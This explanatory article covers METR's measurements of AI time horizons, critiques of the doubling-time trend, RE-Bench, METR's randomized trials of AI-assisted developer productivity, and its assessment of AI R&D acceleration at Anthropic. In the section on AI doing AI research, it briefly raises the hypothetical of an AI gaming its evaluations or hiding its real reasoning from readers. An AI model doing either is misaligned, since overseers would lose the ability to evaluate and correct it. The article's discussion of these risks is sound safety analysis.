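| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | METR |
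| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

To find the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days, although they were four to six times shorter.

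The paper already raised the possibility that growth had sped up, since the 2024 models it tested gave a doubling time of 143 days when taken alone. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The gap between the two figures for 2024 shows how much estimates over a single year depend on a handful of models. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3.3-fold a year at the old rate.

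METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Rein is not among the contributors. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the earlier doubling time was four months. Faisal puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

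A simple extrapolation from September 2025, when Rein recorded his AXRP interview, would have underestimated progress. It would naturally have started from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. By September 2026, the best models would have reached about 8 hours if the length doubled every seven months, or about 22 hours if it doubled every four. Even the faster rate fell short of a work week of about 40 hours, and it was already too slow by February 2026, when it implied about 6.5 hours and Opus 4.6 scored nearly 12.

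The recent figures are also the least certain. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which would mean 6 to 24 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Too few long tasks

The January 2026 task set, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR (2026) increased the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks available, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

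A few tasks can change the result a great deal. In a research note from March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks whose text is public. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks, on which it had done very well. The model could have seen these tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimization problem in general.

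METR defends the trend by arguing that these errors mostly affect all models alike. If the set contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between models' horizons change much less. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon. The argument is weaker for the longest tasks, where errors affect only the newest models. The remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026.

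### Uncertain task lengths

The task lengths are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as relying on an expert's estimate.

Random errors of this size inflate the horizons, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. In a research note, METR estimated this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, lowered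 recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This would be expected if the errors are similar for short and long tasks, because doubling the rated length of every task doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time.

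An error that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's growth trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. If it did, long tasks would look too short relative to easy ones, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. The long tasks whose lengths were overestimated bias the growth estimate in the opposite direction.

### The shape of the curve

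On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty exaggerated their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

The logistic curve causes a similar problem even without the penalty. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting these failures flattens the curve. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the change only improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

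METR tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes are large, but if horizons double every four months, a 35% cut delays the trend by only about ten weeks.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve with a reason behind it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its success rate then halves with every additional *h* minutes, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

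*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would give it a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 26% on METR's curve. Its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. METR estimated 25 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of a quarter to a sixth across models. Taken at face value, those ratios mean that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate allows. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model is fairly reliable on the long tasks it can do at all.

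The ratios don't refute Ord, however, because the 80% horizon is the figure most sensitive to the choice of curve. METR also tested a Weibull curve, a more general version of his idea in which the failure rate can rise or fall over the course of a task. It predicted held-out results about as well as METR's own curve, but a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. The data so far don't show which shape is right, and the choice matters most for estimating how often a model will fail on tasks much longer or shorter than its horizon.

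### Are equal ratios equally hard?

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 to 30 minutes looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether such steps represent equal progress, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take, instead of assuming a straight line.

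Human time predicted difficulty for the models well over the whole range, but difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase required a much larger improvement. The reanalysis substantially changed the estimated horizons of models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

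Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, the scores nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The flat stretch also makes the recent acceleration harder to dismiss, because the acceleration came after the leading models had passed 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder.

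Another problem is that repeated runs were not independent. If they had been, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model eight times on the same task therefore adds much less information than running it on eight different tasks, and METR has few different long tasks.

The relationship between time and difficulty is also unknown for tasks longer than 30 hours, the length of the longest task Nguyen and Fithian analyzed. They see no reason to assume that it stays close to a straight line, and another flat stretch could make horizons jump from days to weeks with little change in ability.

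## Can AI do AI research, and does it speed people up?

METR tracks time horizons mainly because AI systems may come to do most of the work of improving AI, a concern Rein explained on AXRP. AI progress currently takes computing power, money, data and skilled labor. If AI systems can supply the labor, progress could become very rapid, according to some economic models, and evaluation and supervision might not keep up. An AI system might understand its evaluations well enough to game them, or its written reasoning might look harmless while its important reasoning happens where nobody can read it. A company racing to train the next model might not notice these problems in time. Rein also worries that a single organization could gain enough power from such rapid progress to threaten democracy and international stability.

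Computing power and data may limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project takes a day of thinking and programming, then a day of waiting for an experiment to run. AI that did the first day's work instantly would only double the pace, because the experiment would still take a day. Rein thinks it is possible that computing power and data would still limit progress even with several orders of magnitude more research talent.

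Missing skills could limit it too. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that if self-improvement takes five abilities, an AI with four of them is very different from one with all five. Rein called this a legitimate concern about METR's tasks. He partly answered it by saying that the tasks are varied, so results on them should correlate with abilities they don't test directly.

When asked what time horizon would signal that AI was about to speed up its own development, Rein gave a rough threshold of 40 hours, or one working week. At that point it seems at least plausible that a company could hand weeks of work to AI systems. The best models reached about that level in September 2026, a year after the interview. But Rein said he was less confident in the threshold after METR ran a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

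### RE-Bench

METR's most direct early test of AI research ability was RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024. It has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. To see how well people do on them, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

In one task, an expert or AI agent has to repair a language model whose embeddings are in the wrong order. An embedding is the list of numbers the model stores for a word or word fragment. With the order wrong, the model might look up "dog" and get the numbers for "seven". Rein said one can retrain the model or analyze the numbers to work out how they were scrambled. The task takes some intuition about neural networks, and an engineer needs roughly eight hours to do decently well.

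RE-Bench scores attempts on a continuous scale, so partial progress earns partial credit. On each task, the provided starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, though a better solution can score higher. About a quarter of the human attempts matched or beat the reference solution.

The result depended on how much time the AI agents and the human experts had. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test an idea more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made the easy improvements while the experts were still learning the problem. After that, extra time helped the agents much less.

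The 32-hour comparison adds up the time spent on separate attempts and counts only the best result, so the human figure represents several experts who each had eight hours, not one expert working for 32 hours straight. For the agents, more time often meant more fresh starts, which help only if one of them happens to lead to a better idea.

Rein did not coauthor RE-Bench, which has 23 authors. On AXRP he called it a benchmark "we released", speaking for METR. He worked more directly with its data in the time-horizon paper he coauthored, which uses the RE-Bench tasks.

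The 2024 ranking is out of date, since Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on these tasks in METR's later tests. But even a perfect score would leave much of research untested. METR chose each problem and wrote a program that measures progress on it, while researchers often have to decide for themselves which problem is worth a week of work and whether an odd result means anything.

### The 2025 trial with programmers

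Benchmarks test what AI can do alone. To find out whether AI speeds people up, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Rein is the last of the four authors, and the first two share equal credit.

The developers knew their projects very well. They had worked on them for five years on average, and each had submitted about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

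Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they could use a search engine but no generative AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

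This design avoids two weaknesses of earlier studies. Some used artificial exercises, like a simple web server that a model has probably seen many times in training. Others counted lines of code or finished changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. In this study, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

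They completed 246 jobs averaging two hours, 136 of them with AI allowed. The researchers measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Predicted by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Predicted by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Predicted by the developers | −24% |
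| Believed by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Jobs took about 19% longer when AI was allowed, so a job that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%.

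The gap between the measured time and what the developers believed is probably the more important result. The developers were good at telling long jobs from short ones, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and using the tools for months barely changed their minds.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output, and background knowledge the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings, they spent less of their time programming and searching for information when AI was allowed, and more of it writing prompts, waiting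 for the AI and reviewing its output. They were idle somewhat more too.

The slowdown was similar for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Lack of practice, a common objection, may therefore not explain the result. The researchers could not rule out that some developers accepted slower work because it was easier. Several said that using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. Finishing later but less tired may be a sensible choice, even though a measure of time alone would count it as a loss.

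The result applies to experts working on mature projects with early-2025 tools. The researchers point out that AI could still greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change the result even for these developers.

### The follow-up

METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with some of the same developers and many new ones, and published the results in February 2026. The returning developers took about 18% less time when AI was allowed, and the new ones about 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a small slowdown. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the results as new data on how AI "accelerates" software developers.

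By then it had become hard to find developers willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial will find no speedup. This selection probably made AI look less useful than it was. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that METR called its results "very weak evidence".

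The follow-up therefore suggests that the slowdown had ended by early 2026, but it doesn't establish how large the speedup was. It also shows that randomized trials of this kind get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

Companies' own data can't easily replace such trials. *Vibe Coding* describes measurements by Faros AI, a software analytics company, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but bugs per developer, incidents per change and time spent on code review had all grown several times faster than those gains. Extra review can use up some of the time a team saves by writing code with AI.

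### How high scores and a slowdown can both be true

In early 2025, AI agents could complete many benchmark tasks that take people an hour, while AI tools slowed skilled developers down on jobs of about that length. A simple model shows how both can happen. Say a developer needs *T* minutes to do a job herself. Trying AI first costs her *c* minutes of prompting and checking, and the AI's work is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, she does the job by hand. Her average time is then *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so AI saves time only if

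*p* > *c*/*T*.

If *c* is 10 minutes, a newcomer who needs an hour for a task saves time if the AI's success rate is above 17%. A maintainer who knows the code and needs only 12 minutes saves time only if the rate is above 83%. The same AI can therefore speed up the newcomer and slow down the maintainer. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, so they are closer to the newcomer's case, while the trial tested maintainers.

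The probability *p* is also lower in real projects than on benchmarks, because the work must meet requirements that a grading program doesn't check. Becker and colleagues found early signs of this when they ran agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks from some of the same projects. The agents often got the core function right, which could be enough to pass a benchmark. But they typically left out important documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules, so a maintainer would send the work back.

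At the time of the AXRP interview, Rein was studying this problem. He had spent the previous weeks labeling dozens of AI attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks from open-source projects, scored by automatic tests. He wanted to know how often a model passes the tests but breaks other code, or writes something too poor to count as a success. He was also looking for correct solutions that the tests reject because whoever wrote them had a particular implementation in mind. Such rejections can make a benchmark understate a model's ability, although Rein thought METR's automatic scoring might lead it to overestimate models.

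Benchmark tasks also come with clear goals. Rein said a colleague would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because the model is told what to do and a program scores the result. He said that in real work, people often find it hard just to decide what needs doing.

Rein said the trial and the time-horizon results are "probably not as in conflict as they might seem", but that the trial left him more uncertain about how AI systems and people work together. People may turn out to be limited by how clearly they can specify a task. For example, an AI that can do a week's work saves little time if writing the instructions takes four days.

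The dispute continues with much stronger models. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's chart, with figures on work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is the difference between a week's work and little more than an hour's. Part of the gap may be due to conversion, because the extrapolations come from general benchmark scores converted to METR's scale.

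### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The trial affected how METR judges companies' claims about their own research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, which relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticized the survey as small and badly framed, and said METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

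METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to measuring the feedback loop that Rein described. METR published the results as an organization, and nothing shows that Rein took part. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment for the work.

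METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

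Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the idea that limits on computing power and data will soon cancel out the gains from AI labor, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI did nearly all of the research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

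Readers cannot verify much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

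Some forecasters have relied heavily on these numbers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. In August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. That is a large change to base on an attribution that METR called a guess and that outsiders can't check.

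METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) largely agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Tasks that call for judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on parts of research that a program cannot easily grade. Newsroom America describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

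METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they are well placed to judge the results, but they may also be hard to please. A model can speed up research without being good at every part of it. A company can have its people choose the projects and AI do the programming, which would be consistent with an acceleration that is real but far from a runaway process.

Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A year before these results, Rein had called it an open question how far those gains carry over to messier work that no computer can check. If they carry over poorly, he said, companies may need large amounts of human data to improve models at such work. In the November tests, which bear on this question, models were still weaker at judgment than at coding.
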